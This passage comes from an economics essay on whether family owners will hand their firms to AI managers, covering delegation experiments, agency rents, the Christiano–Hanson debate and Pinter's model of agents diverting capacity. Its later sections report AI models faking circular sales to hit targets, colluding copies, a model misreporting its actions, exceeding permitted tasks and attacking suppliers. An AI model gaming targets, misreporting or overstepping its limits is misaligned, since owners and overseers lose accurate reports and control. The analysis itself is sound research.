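|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | keep | 16.3 percent | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | keep | 13.9 percent | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | delegate | 35.5 percent | 19.1 | 24.9 |
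| 35 | 20 | delegate | 42.7 percent | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Where delegating paid, principals who delegated earned 30 and 45 percent more than those who didn't, yet most kept authority. Part of that gap could arise because shrewder players were the ones who delegated. To check, Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, and used each principal's answer to calculate whether she would have earned more by delegating. Among principals who kept authority when they should have delegated, their own expectations implied that delegating would have earned them more in 68 percent of cases when the agent's payoff from her card was 35, and in 92 percent when it was 20.

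Practice increased delegation only a little. In an extra version with 50 rounds and a bigger reward for delegating, the 32 principals' delegation rate rose over the first 25 rounds, then levelled off at about 56 percent. Most had settled into a habit by then. Those who mainly kept authority gave it up in only 11 percent of the later rounds, and those who mainly delegated kept it in 12.5 percent. That looks more like a difference in preference than a mistake people hadn't yet noticed.

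Much of the reluctance to delegate seems to come from a dislike of being overruled. Some principals delegated, learned which card was best for them, and then saw the agent choose another. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing, although both groups earned the same from the agent's card. When Fehr and colleagues changed the game so that principals never learned the cards' values, and so could never be overruled, they delegated more often even though they had less to gain. The researchers suggest that people are avoiding regret, since a principal who knows the better card can see what she lost.

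The daughter knows the furniture trade, so unlike a shareholder who has never seen the workshop, she would often have her own opinion when an AI manager dropped a product or closed a showroom. If the experiment is a guide, the people best able to check an AI manager will be the most reluctant to have one, and that reluctance should fade in a family that no longer knows the business well enough to disagree with the manager.

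After delegating, players most often spent nothing on searching, although a 5 percent chance of learning the cards cost only about 0.06 points and could help when the agent found nothing. An owner who did the same with an AI manager would hand over the decisions and stop reading the accounts. The agency loss of 10 in the furniture example assumes that someone keeps monitoring the manager.

### Betting on oneself

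In the card game, the agent and the principal want different cards, so the principal has some reason to be wary of the agent. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) removed this conflict in *The Control Premium*. Their participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner answering a quiz question correctly, and the partner gained nothing by answering wrongly.

An earlier version of the study, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), describes the method in detail. There were 108 participants at the University of Delaware. In the main versions of the experiment, participants saw each question for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that they, or their partner, would answer it correctly. Each participant then made ten choices between a bet on one of their own answers and a bet on one of their partner's, with both estimates in view. Either bet paid $20 if the answer was right. Someone who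 cared only about money would choose the bet with the higher estimate.

In the published results, participants bet on themselves 64.9 percent of the time, but would have done so 56.4 percent of the time if they had followed their own estimates. On average, they gave up 8 to 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to keep control.

If owners felt the same way about a company worth 100, control would be worth between 8 and 15 to them. A sole owner who stood to gain 15 from an AI manager would delegate if control were worth anything less than 15. The furniture family, which has 40 percent of the shares and would gain only 6, would refuse even if control were worth 8. The low end of this range matches the invented figure of 8 by coincidence, and a family might not give up the same proportion of a fortune that a student gives up on a $20 bet.

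People also differed a lot around the average. In the earlier version, 69 participants chose as if they had a fixed price for control. By the more cautious of two estimates of that price, 45 would pay nothing, 6 would pay to avoid control, and 18 would give up about $3 a bet to keep it. A bet earned about $8 on average, so those 18 would give up more than a third of their expected earnings. People who still run their own companies have had plenty of chances to sell or to hire a manager, so they probably resemble the 18 more than the 45.

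Participants gave up expected earnings to keep control mostly when the loss was small. When the two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other, they bet on themselves 66 percent of the time, although their estimates justified doing so only 54 percent of the time. When they rated the partner more than 20 points higher, almost everybody bet on the partner. An owner would show the same reluctance toward an AI manager slightly better than the daughter, but might not if the AI were far better.

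Owens and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the excess bets on oneself to overconfidence and one-third to a preference for control. The questions were matched so that betting on oneself would be the better choice half the time, but participants overrated themselves, and following their own estimates would have led them to do it in 56 percent of cases. A year of comparing the AI system's choices with the daughter's could show the furniture family that it had overrated her, but the family might keep her anyway. Telling participants more about their partner's ability did not clearly reduce what they would pay to keep control. In another version, participants who never saw any estimates bet on themselves even more often, so a family that never puts a number on the AI manager's advantage will probably find it easier to ignore.

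Other experiments also found that people value the right to decide for its own sake. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured this value separately from what the right helps its holder earn, and found it in a large majority of participants. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, by João Ferreira and co-authors, tested three possible reasons for it in experiments in France and Japan: a desire for independence from other people, a desire for power, and a desire to rely on oneself. Only the desire to rely on oneself had a significant effect, in both countries.

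### What it costs to appoint an heir

Far more money is at stake in companies, although nobody writes down what control is worth. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2006), Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues studied 5,334 changes of chief executive at Danish limited liability companies between 1994 and 2002. In a third of them (1,776), the new chief executive was related to the old one by blood or marriage. The study compared the ratio of operating profit to assets, which averaged 6.5 percent, in the three years before each change and the three years after.

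Companies that appointed an outsider improved their profitability by 1.3 percentage points relative to their industries, while companies that appointed a relative hardly changed. The gap was 1.4 points, or about a fifth of average profitability. Bennedsen and colleagues note that one of them, Francisco Pérez-González, had found a gap of similar size among listed American companies.

A simple comparison like this can mislead, because owners don't choose successors at random. The companies that went to relatives had been more profitable beforehand than those that went to outsiders, at 7.4 percent against 6.1 percent. Perhaps families keep healthy companies for their children and hire outsiders when a company is in trouble.

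The researchers therefore used the sex of the departing chief executive's first child, which affects who gets the job but not how the company is doing. A relative took over in 39 percent of cases when that child was a boy and 29.4 percent when it was a girl. Companies in the two groups had been about equally large and profitable before the change. Afterwards, profitability in the firstborn-son group fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points relative to the other group.

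A firstborn son changed the choice of successor in only about one case in ten, so if that whole difference comes from those cases, the loss in each must be about ten times as large. Estimates vary with the method, but Bennedsen and colleagues conclude that appointing a relative costs at least four percentage points. A check that used the deaths of chief executives in the year of the change gave 3.7. With a four-point loss, a company earning the average 6.5 percent would fall to 2.5 percent, losing more than half its operating profit.

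These estimates describe families whose choice depended on whether their first child was a son. A family that would give the job to its ablest child, whoever that was, might lose much less. The researchers found no clear loss in industries where relatives often take over, and the largest losses in fast-growing industries and those with highly skilled workers. They also considered whether relatives make as much profit as outsiders but hide more of it from the accounts. The gap remained in larger companies and in those with a formal board, where hiding profit is harder.

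The most useful result for the furniture family is that the profit gap was almost the same size at companies where a member of the departing chief executive's family stayed on the board. A family could hire an outsider, keep a board seat to watch him, and still get the better profits. Delegating to an AI manager while keeping the right to take the job back would be a similar arrangement, if the family could understand what the AI was doing.

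A loss of more than half the profits is far above the 8 to 15 percent that people gave up in the quiz experiment. If it lasted, an owner who knew about it would be paying a very high price to have a son run the firm. But many of these families probably expected the son to do well. The Danish figures therefore measure what family management costs, which may be much more than owners would knowingly pay for it.

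Evidence from poorer countries is harder to interpret. VoxDev's *Dynastic family CEO successions lead to worse management*, which draws on interviews with more than 2,700 firms in 2014, raises the possibility that some family firms are so bad that only a relative would take them on. In that case, the poor management would be due to the firm rather than the heir.

### Whether a machine is easier to accept

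The players in these games could hand control to another person, and the Danish families could hand it to another human chief executive. According to the paper *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they had some small influence on the prediction.

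If that holds for companies, owners may accept an AI manager once they can adjust its decisions slightly. Suppose the AI system sets the price of every chair, and the daughter may move any price by up to 3 percent. Her changes cost the company 1, so the net gain from delegating falls from 15 to 14, but having some say over prices is worth 3 to the family. The family then gives up control worth 5 instead of 8 and gains 5.6 on its 40 percent of the shares, so it delegates. The limit matters because a daughter who could move prices by any amount might undo most of the gain from delegating.

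It isn't clear whether people would rather delegate to software or to a person. *Don't patronize me!* also cites Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014), who found that people prefer others not to affect what they earn. Owners who feel this way might find an AI manager less intrusive than a hired professional. But if the French and Japanese results are right, and people mainly want to rely on themselves, an AI manager wouldn't help, because delegating to software makes an owner no more self-reliant than delegating to a person.

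The 2016 research is also old by the standards of AI. Its algorithms made predictions, and people have since become used to software that writes, plans and gives advice. Familiarity may have reduced some of the resistance, though many principals in the card game still held on to authority after 50 rounds. A good test today would let people with their own money at stake choose between keeping control, delegating to a human expert, and delegating to an AI agent with the same record as the expert. Any difference in how often they chose the expert and the agent would then come from feelings about machines rather than from a difference in skill.

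### Whether competition removes owners who refuse

Owners who turn down better managers may not be able to do so for long. Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to lose influence gradually, think competition will push owners into delegating. Take two furniture makers of equal size. One grows 3 percent a year under its owner, and the other grows 10 percent a year under an AI manager. After 20 years the owner-run company is 1.8 times its original size and the AI-run company 6.7 times, so the owner-run company has about 21 percent of their combined size. In general, if the owner-run company grows at rate g and the AI-run company at rate h, the owner-run company's share after t years is

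1 / (1 + ((1 + h)/(1 + g))ᵗ).

The seven-point gap in growth is invented. The Danish gaps in profitability give a rough idea of how large a real gap in growth might be, if a company puts all its extra profit into growth.

| Growth of the AI-run company, against 3 percent for the owner-run company | Where the gap comes from | Owner-run company's share after 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
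| 4.4 percent | simple comparison of Danish successors | 43 percent | 34 percent |
| 7 percent | Danish estimate based on the first child | 32 percent | 13 percent |
| 10 percent | invented | 21 percent | 4 percent |

AI managers could come to run most of an industry even if most owners choose to stay in charge. In an experiment by Fehr and colleagues, principals delegated in roughly 40 percent of the rounds in which delegating was profitable. Suppose that four of ten equally large furniture makers delegate to AI managers and grow 10 percent a year, while the other six grow 3 percent. After 20 years, the four would have 71 percent of the industry.

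A company can lose market share without going out of business. The owner-run company in the example is nearly twice as large as when it started, and its owner may be content. If the market didn't grow, though, the company would be in trouble. A 21 percent share would mean that its sales had fallen by more than half, probably because the AI-run company had taken its customers by cutting prices.

How long an owner who refuses an AI manager can last then depends on the business's costs and savings. Suppose a chair costs a family $90 to make and sells for $100. A rival's AI manager cuts the cost to $75 and the price to $92. If the family matches that price, it still makes $2 a chair, which it can accept indefinitely if it owns the workshop and has no debt. A family that needs $6 a chair to pay interest on a loan can't, and its bank would probably press it to change managers well before its last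 customer left. At a price of $85, even the family without debt loses $5 a chair and has to draw on its savings to stay in charge.

Market power also protects owners who refuse to delegate. A company with a famous name or the only showroom in town can charge more than its rivals, and its owner can give up some of the extra profit to stay in charge. Rivals also need time to expand. An AI manager may plan a new factory in an afternoon, but the company still has to build it, find timber and train joiners. A furniture maker that refuses will probably last much longer than a software company that does, because a software company's rivals can serve its customers without building factories.

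Heir-run companies show how slowly competition can remove badly managed firms. According to Bennedsen and colleagues, founders or their descendants control most firms around the world. Danish companies run by relatives went bankrupt or into liquidation no less often than others, and among the less profitable half of companies they did so more often. So competition removes some badly managed firms, starting with those that have little profit to spare. But families tended to hand down companies that were already more profitable than average, and these could lose a lot of potential profit and still look healthy beside their competitors. New founders also keep starting family firms, so their number can hold up even as some fail.

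An owner who refuses to delegate may lose ground faster to AI-run rivals than heirs did to human-run ones. Good human managers are scarce, so an heir's competitors were often run by people not much better than the heir. A supplier could sell every competitor the same AI manager within a year or so, and the AI's advantage could grow with each new version. But the owner could buy it too. If the owner in the two-company example delegates after ten years and the company then also grows at 10 percent, its share of the combined size stops falling and is 34 percent after 20 years instead of 21.

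Competition may therefore persuade owners to delegate before it ruins them. The furniture family refuses because it would gain only 6 from delegating and values control at 8. Suppose competition from rivals with AI managers reduced the company's value under the daughter to less than 95, but the company would still be worth 115 under its own AI manager after the fee and the agency loss. The family's 40 percent share of the gain would then exceed 8, and the family would delegate. But rivals with AI managers would probably reduce both values. If the company were worth 80 under the daughter and 95 under an AI manager, the family would still gain only 6 from delegating, so it would keep her in the job even though the company had lost a fifth of its value.

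## Whether owners keep the profit when the manager knows more than they do

If the furniture family hires an AI manager, it will see the company's profits but not how much larger they could have been. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much this costs an owner. People who study AI disagree about whether the cost will rise as managers become more capable.

### What an owner pays a manager nobody can watch

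Suppose the manager launches a new range of chairs, which will either succeed or fail. The range succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.6 if not. Working hard costs the manager 1. The family sees only whether the chairs sell, so it can pay a bonus for success but not for effort. It can't fine the manager for failure, because the manager has no money.

If the bonus is b, a manager that works hard expects 0.8b − 1, and one that slacks expects 0.6b. It will work hard only if

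0.8b − 1 ≥ 0.6b,

so the bonus must be at least 5. The manager's expected pay is then 0.8 × 5 = 4. If the family could watch it work, it would accept 1. The other 3 is the agency rent.

Now suppose that effort matters less, and that a slack manager succeeds with probability 0.7. The bonus must be at least 10, the expected pay is 8, and the rent is 7. The family pays more for effort that achieves less, because good sales have become weaker evidence that the manager tried. In general, if effort costs c and raises the chance of success from p to q, the rent is

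p × c / (q − p).

Sometimes the family does better by tolerating slacking. Suppose a successful range is worth 15 to the family, and hard work adds 3 to what it can expect and costs the manager only 1. The family would have to pay 4 to get that 3, so it offers no bonus. The forgone net gain of 2 is an agency loss. The family would pay for effort only if success were worth more than 20, or more than 80 in the second case.

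Better monitoring cuts the rent sharply. Suppose the family checks the manager's records, catches a slack manager half the time, and withholds the bonus when it does. A slack manager's expected bonus is then only 0.3b, so in the first case a bonus of 2 is enough and the rent falls from 3 to 0.6.

A fine would remove the rent. If the manager received 2 for success and paid 3 for failure, it would expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, exactly enough to compensate it for the work, and it would still have the same reason to try. The AI system can't pay a fine, but its supplier can, so the family could ask the supplier to accept those terms. The supplier would then have to get the system to work hard, which it can do better than the family can because it trains the system. It might still refuse, since one flaw could make the product ranges of a thousand customers fail in the same year.

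The rent also limits how far competition can cut the cost of delegating. When rival suppliers cut the furniture company's fee from 5 to 1, the net gain from delegating rose to 19. A rent of 3 for the manager would reduce that gain to 16, and a rent of 7 would reduce it to 12. A sole owner who values control at 8 would still delegate in both cases and would refuse only if the rent exceeded 11.

### Effort and pay for a machine

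Software doesn't get tired or draw a salary, so it isn't obvious that principal-agent models apply to it. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, expect AI systems to work for people by default rather than for a wage. They think the models still apply if pay is replaced by something else the AI system cares about, such as computing power. The agent's rent is then the extra computing power it can use for its own purposes.

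Effort would be whatever the system gives up by doing the family's work properly. It might, for example, spend its time on the figures the family looks at instead of on the chairs. Keeping the job could also count as pay, if the system prefers to go on running the company.

One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post thought the real contract with an AI system is its training, because training sets its goals. If a developer trained the system perfectly, it would give up nothing by doing good work, and there would be no rent. On this reading, the rent comes from errors in training, which the family cannot measure.

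An AI system also has to be able to keep what it gains. Carlier and Davidson note that people will switch some systems off after each task, which makes it hard for those systems to save anything. Other systems might put money in a bank account, buy hardware or win influence over people. Since people will own the first AI systems, Carlier and Davidson suggest studying slaves who managed to earn rents.

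### Whether cleverer managers take more

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could lose influence to AI systems. In one, machine learning makes companies and governments better at getting what they can measure, and the measures drift away from what people want. In the other, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

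The economist Robin Hanson replied that same year that Christiano was describing agents who fail the people they work for, a subject with a large literature in economics, law and political science. That literature hasn't found that cleverer agents do more harm, other things being equal. Its models usually assume that agents are already perfectly rational, and the agents in them earn only modest rents.

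Christiano answered that the same models assume perfectly rational employers. An employer who can't follow the agent's reasoning is much like one who lacks information, and missing information raises the cost of delegating. Hanson thought that only some information matters, mainly about the agent's ability and effort, and saw no reason why a cleverer agent would have much more of it to hide. He added that a few models do pair a limited employer with a perfectly rational agent, and that these don't produce huge rents either.

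The chairs example could support either of them, because a cleverer manager's rent can rise or fall. If cleverness raises the manager's chance of success without effort from 0.6 to 0.7, its rent rises from 3 to 7. If cleverness also raises the chance of success with effort from 0.8 to 0.95, the rent falls to 2.8. If it only halves the cost of effort, the rent falls from 3 to 1.5.

Hanson also asked people to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king, who needs advisers to manage his wealth. He doubted that cleverer advisers would make the child worse off. Christiano replied that the child would be worse off once the king next door had cleverer advisers too. The rivalry between the kingdoms, he argued, would become too complicated for the child to follow, so he would have to leave more and more to his advisers. The furniture family would be in this position if AI managers ran every rival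 company. It could keep its profits while understanding less each year about how the company earned them.

Carlier and Davidson later asked Christiano whether his scenario needs unusually high rents. He said it doesn't, because ordinary rents would make AI systems richer as a group, and people would face a rival for the first time. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would still have a smaller share of influence over the future, and he thinks they care about that as well as their wealth.

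So Hanson can be right that rents will be modest, and Christiano can still be right that influence will pass to AI systems. They agree that AI systems would get rich only through rents. Hanson compares AI systems to slaves, whose owners took most of what they earned above subsistence, and expects the owners of AI to likewise take most of the wealth it creates. But a modest rent can still be a large share of the proceeds. If a successful range of chairs is worth 30, the family expects 24 from it, and a rent of 3 takes an eighth of that. An AI system that kept and reinvested its rent would cause some of the leakage that Millidge fears.

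### Why the models don't settle it

Carlier and Davidson conclude that the economic literature gives little evidence for either side, because its models assume too much. After a long search that included asking several specialists, they found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a great deal, as they do with the numbers for the chairs, so Carlier and Davidson don't expect a general answer to how big an AI system's rents will be.

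Most models also assume that the employer knows everything the agent could do. The economist Daniel Garrett gave Carlier and Davidson an example where this fails. An employer rewards an agent for cutting carbon dioxide, thinking the only way to do it is to capture the gas. The agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, so the employer has unknowingly given it an incentive to use that reaction. Economists rarely write such models because the conclusion is obvious. The lack of these models is therefore no evidence that an AI manager won't find a method its owners never considered.

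The models also generally assume that courts enforce contracts. Carlier and Davidson think this is reasonable, since people would soon stop using AI systems they couldn't hold to an agreement. One reader objected that people might well keep using them if the breaches were small and the systems were profitable. An owner who earned an extra 15 a year from an AI manager would probably overlook a breach that cost 1, and might not notice the breaches growing.

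Even a correct figure for the rent would leave out harm the agent later does with the money. Carlier and Davidson point out that if an agent spends its pay on a gun and later shoots its employer, the rent is only the pay.

### An auction between copies

Competition among managers might shrink the manager's rent. Carlier and Davidson quote a paper on agency rents which argues that an employer could auction the job among otherwise identical agents and choose the one with the smallest incentive problem. AI systems seem well suited to this, because a supplier can create as many bidders as needed by copying a system.

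In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked why bidding wouldn't remove the rent entirely. In the chair example, it can't. Suppose a manager offers to launch the range for a bonus of 4 instead of 5. It would then expect 2.2 from working hard and 2.4 from slacking, so it would slack, and the family should turn the offer down. A manager with savings could return the rent to the family by paying 3 up front for the job, but an AI system has no savings unless somebody provides them.

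An auction helps if the bidders differ. If one manager gives up 1 by working hard and another gives up 0.5, the family can hire the second with a bonus of 2.5 and a rent of 1.5. Copies of one AI system presumably have the same aims and give up the same amount by working hard, so the family gains nothing by choosing among them. It would have to invite bids from different developers' systems and find out which was most inclined to work in the family's interest, and every bidder has reason to exaggerate that inclination.

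The family has the same problem if it asks one copy of the AI to check another's work. A checker that shares the manager's aims may approve what the manager did, even if the two never communicate.

### How wages restrain AI managers

Markets might keep AI managers at work even if owners can't. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which every firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent does useful work with part of it. It diverts the rest to an unauthorised task that earns it a "proxy score", meaning an apparent achievement that the owner wouldn't pay for, such as passing a software test without writing software that works. The owner knows that the agent cares about the score but can't control how it uses the capacity. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, has the agent maximise

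m × (profit from useful work) + (score from diverted capacity),

where m is the fraction of the profit that the firm can expect to keep after allowing for disasters. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the last. The agent therefore stops diverting when the next unit would cost more in profit than it added to the score. If it cares only slightly about the score, it may divert nothing, so an AI manager can have the wrong aims and still do its job.

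Suppose all the agents divert more. The firms have less useful AI work to combine with their staff, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until they all have jobs. With labour cheaper, each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more profit. An agent would therefore give up more by diverting that unit, which limits diversion. Pinter calls this price discipline.

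This discipline limits the owners' losses but doesn't compensate them, because output and profits still fall when agents divert. It also works only if the agents care about profit, perhaps because the firm's revenue pays for their computing power. The furniture family can't create it alone, since one company's hiring barely affects the wage.

### Two outcomes from the same managers

Pinter then supposes that diversion makes a shared disaster more likely. One firm's agents might attack another firm's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, or a failure at one firm might spread through systems that many firms share. The disaster destroys part of everybody's income, but the agents keep their scores. As agents divert more, they expect less profit to survive, so useful work becomes less attractive compared with the score, and they divert even more.

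This can outweigh the effect of lower wages, and the same economy can then settle into either low or high diversion. Each agent diverts more when it expects more diversion overall, because profits then look less safe. The table gives Pinter's example, with the last two columns calculated from his formulas.

| What agents expect | Capacity diverted | Chance of a common disaster | Output before any disaster, compared with no diversion |
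|---|---|---|---|
| Little diversion | 3 percent | 14 percent | 99 percent |
| A lot of diversion | 87 percent | 99 percent | 66 percent |

A third state, at about 35 percent, is unstable, so a slight shift in expectations would move the economy to one of the other two.

Pinter chose extreme numbers, with a disaster that destroys 99 percent of output, to show that two outcomes are possible. With milder numbers there is only one outcome. The example still matters to owners because the agents have the same aims in both rows. A family that had carefully tested its AI manager in the first state would have learned little about how it would behave in the second.

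Owners also build too much AI capacity in Pinter's basic model, because each one counts the extra profit from its own capacity and ignores the small addition to everybody's risk. People would be better off if all owners cut back a little. In his example with two industries, owners build too little capacity in one of them, because adding capacity there makes the other industry's product scarce and draws the other industry's agents back to useful work.

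### What checking can and can't do

An owner in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad work. This reduces diversion, but owners gain less from it than each of them expects. When all firms verify more, useful production expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and undoes part of the improvement. Without common disasters, people would be slightly better off if all owners verified a little less than they choose to. When such disasters are possible, more verification also makes everyone safer, so it can leave people better or worse off overall.

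Pinter finds a clearer gain when owners move a little money from AI capacity to verification. Diversion and the risk of disaster fall, while useful output stays roughly the same because better-behaved agents make up for the lost capacity. An owner acting alone has no reason to do this, since it has already chosen the mix that earns it the most.

### Numbers from language models

Nobody has measured how much capacity AI agents divert, so Pinter asked four language models to guess, collecting three assessments from each. The models were made by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each assessment covered 10,000 hypothetical software firms over one year. It estimated how much capacity the agents would divert, how likely a shared disaster would be if they diverted 10 percent, and how much income would remain afterward.

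The central estimates imply that agents divert between 1 and 6.6 percent of capacity, and that the yearly chance of a common disaster is between 0.1 and 1.3 percent. Each case has only one outcome, and the fear of disaster adds almost nothing to diversion. Two of the 36 scenarios the models generated are much worse, with disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

This is weak evidence. Pinter says the low level of diversion is largely an input to the exercise, because the language models supplied it. The models may know little about how AI agents behave at real firms, and they were judging systems much like themselves. As a next step, he suggests measuring how much capacity agents actually divert.

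### One controller at many firms

If one supplier ran the AI managers at most firms, its system would be large enough to affect wages and the risk of disaster. Pinter finds that this has two opposing effects on the system's incentive to divert. When the system does less useful work everywhere, wages fall, so its clients' profits fall by less than their output does, and the system gives up less by diverting. But its diversion also raises the risk to all its clients' profits, an effect a small agent would ignore.

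The fear of disaster is much the stronger effect in Pinter's extreme example, but much the weaker one under the language models' central estimates, which put disasters as rare and mild. Under the first set of answers from Anthropic's Claude, many small agents would divert 2 percent of capacity. Pinter's formula then implies that four equal controllers would divert about 10 percent, and a single controller of the whole economy about 45 percent. These figures depend on his assumptions that wages take 60 percent of output and that the rewards of diversion diminish slowly. Still, they give owners a reason, apart from the fee, to want several suppliers.

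### Fake sales in the coffee trade

AI agents have already cheated to meet a target in a simulation. In one version of a coffee trade simulated by Sugiura and colleagues, a board gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue over 30 days. Under the instructions, a roaster that hit the target would keep the role and one that missed it would be replaced. Nothing else counted, and the agents could choose their own methods. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and the researchers varied the model that ran the other.

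On the first day of one run, Astra suggested to its rival that they buy 30 kilograms of roasted coffee from each other at $1,000 a kilogram. Each would record $30,000 in sales, but neither would be better off. When the rival was another copy of Astra, the two made such a trade in all three runs, at about 60 times the market price. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but refused every time.

The researchers then replaced the revenue target with a profit target of $8,000. Two copies of Astra each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee, which had cost about $7, for $12,000. Each recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and kept the kilogram it had bought on its books as stock worth $12,000. One of them then turned down real orders from both shops because filling them would have used up the expensive kilogram. When the simulation revalued stock at market prices at the end of the run, such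 trades became rare.

| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no revaluation of stock | Profit target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The figures show how many runs included a circular trade at an inflated price. Under a revenue target, two copies of Astra always went along with the trade, which supports the worry about using one copy to check another. But choosing a different developer's system isn't enough, because Kimi also went along every time.

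Cheating of this kind increases the agency rent. If a manager can make a bad range of chairs look successful, it has a better chance of a bonus without real effort. If that chance is 0.75, compared with 0.8 with effort, the bonus has to be 20 and the rent is 15. If it rises to 0.8, no bonus will make the manager work.

One extra sentence in the instructions stopped the inflated trades in all three runs, whether it said that an outside auditor would review every transaction or that fake sales were fraud. This did not leave the owner better off. The board had asked for revenue, so the Astra agents now pursued it by selling real coffee below cost. Their roaster made about $190 over the month when it cheated, but lost about $2,100 after the audit warning and $3,900 after the agents were told that fake sales were fraud.

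Three runs per setting can show only a tendency. The instructions also invited misconduct by stating that profit was irrelevant, and a real auditor might not have counted the fake sales as revenue. Sugiura and colleagues saw no misconduct in the main 90-day runs, where the agents just had to earn as much as they could. The furniture family would be wise to reward its AI manager for profit over several years and to have someone independent value the stock.

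### A model its maker held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October as a successor to the model in the coffee trade. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

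Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model left tasks unfinished less often than before. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. An owner wants both from a chief executive. The family would like a manager that keeps trying when a timber supplier says no, but also tells them before signing a contract with a new one.

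The predecessor had similar problems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on software suppliers in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none in a smaller set of tests on GPT-5.5. In some runs it reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off during these tests, and the model may have suspected that the scenarios were simulated.

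The three results are some evidence against Hanson's view that smarter agents aren't worse agents, since OpenAI's more capable models overstepped more often. But all three come from one developer, whose training methods may be the cause. In the coffee trade, the model that refused to cheat also earned the most in the main runs, so a more capable model doesn't have to be less honest.

Owners can take some comfort that OpenAI found the problem and gave up a planned release because of it. A supplier also loses customers if its AI managers deceive them. But the family couldn't have run these tests itself, and it would depend on the supplier to repeat them for each new version. If the family spent a year comparing the AI manager's choices with the daughter's, it would learn only about the version it had tried. The next version might be better at selling chairs and worse at reporting what it had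 done.

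## Why ownership pays people who have no special ability

A family that can't check everything its AI manager tells it may still profit from a company it owns, because much of what owners earn has never depended on good management. A child who inherits a block of flats collects the rent whether or not she is good at business.

### What owners earn without skill

The simplest return to ownership is payment for waiting. A person who lends the government $1,000 for a year and gets back $1,030 has done nothing except go without the money. No AI manager could do that any better, so lenders would still earn interest if every owner had one. The rate could change, though. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI shifts income towards capital owners, who save a large part of it, and that their saving lowers the interest rate over time. If the rate fell to 1 percent,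 the lender would earn $10 instead of $30. Firms that borrow to build data centres push the rate up, and so do people who save less because they expect to be richer.

Owners also earn something for bearing risk. Suppose the saver puts the $1,000 into a fund that holds every listed company, and makes $70 in an average year. About $30 of that is for waiting. The other $40 is compensation for the risk of years when the fund loses a third of its value. Earning it takes no skill, only enough nerve and other money not to sell in a bad year. An AI manager can steer one company away from trouble but can't prevent a recession that hits them all, so somebody will still have to bear that risk and will want payment for it. AI may also add to the risk. Caballero argues that high prices for AI companies can create lasting productive capacity even if the prices later fall. Investors who bought at the peak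 would still lose money.

Some assets pay because they are scarce. A farmer whose field lies beside a large power line might earn 50 a year from wheat, then be offered 500 by a data-centre operator. He needed no foresight, since his grandfather bought the field for its soil. Good AI managers can't make more fields beside that power line, so this rent would survive, and it might rise as more firms bid for sites and electricity. A rent on computing power would probably fade sooner, because manufacturers can build more chips.

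The owner of the only bridge into a town has market power and can charge far more than the upkeep costs. Getting the bridge built may have taken skill, but collecting the toll doesn't. If rivals stayed away because few people knew how to build and run a bridge, AI managers would remove that obstacle and the toll would fall. But if the council permits only one bridge, the owner can keep charging the high toll.

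Other returns go to people who can buy what most savers can't. Trammell and Patel point out that an American can't get a direct stake in the AI company xAI through a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman can buy one. He needs money and connections, not skill, and an AI adviser that recommended the same investment to everyone couldn't get everyone in. Access may already matter more than it used to, since *Household Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) reports that private firms' share of the net value of patents rose from 16 to 39 percent.

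The gain from owning an asset also depends on when someone buys it. If buyers want a return of 5 percent, the farmer's field sells for 1,000 while it earns 50 and for 10,000 once it earns 500. The farmer gains 9,000, but whoever buys the field from him afterwards earns the same 5 percent as on any other field. Scarcity and market power therefore reward people who owned the asset before everyone else saw its value. Someone with no talent for prediction can be sure of owning such assets early only by holding a little of everything.

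### Holding the whole market

An owner of capital with no expertise can match the average expert investor by holding the whole market instead of choosing shares. The economist William Sharpe proved this in 1991, and investors have since accepted his argument almost without question, according to the CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025).

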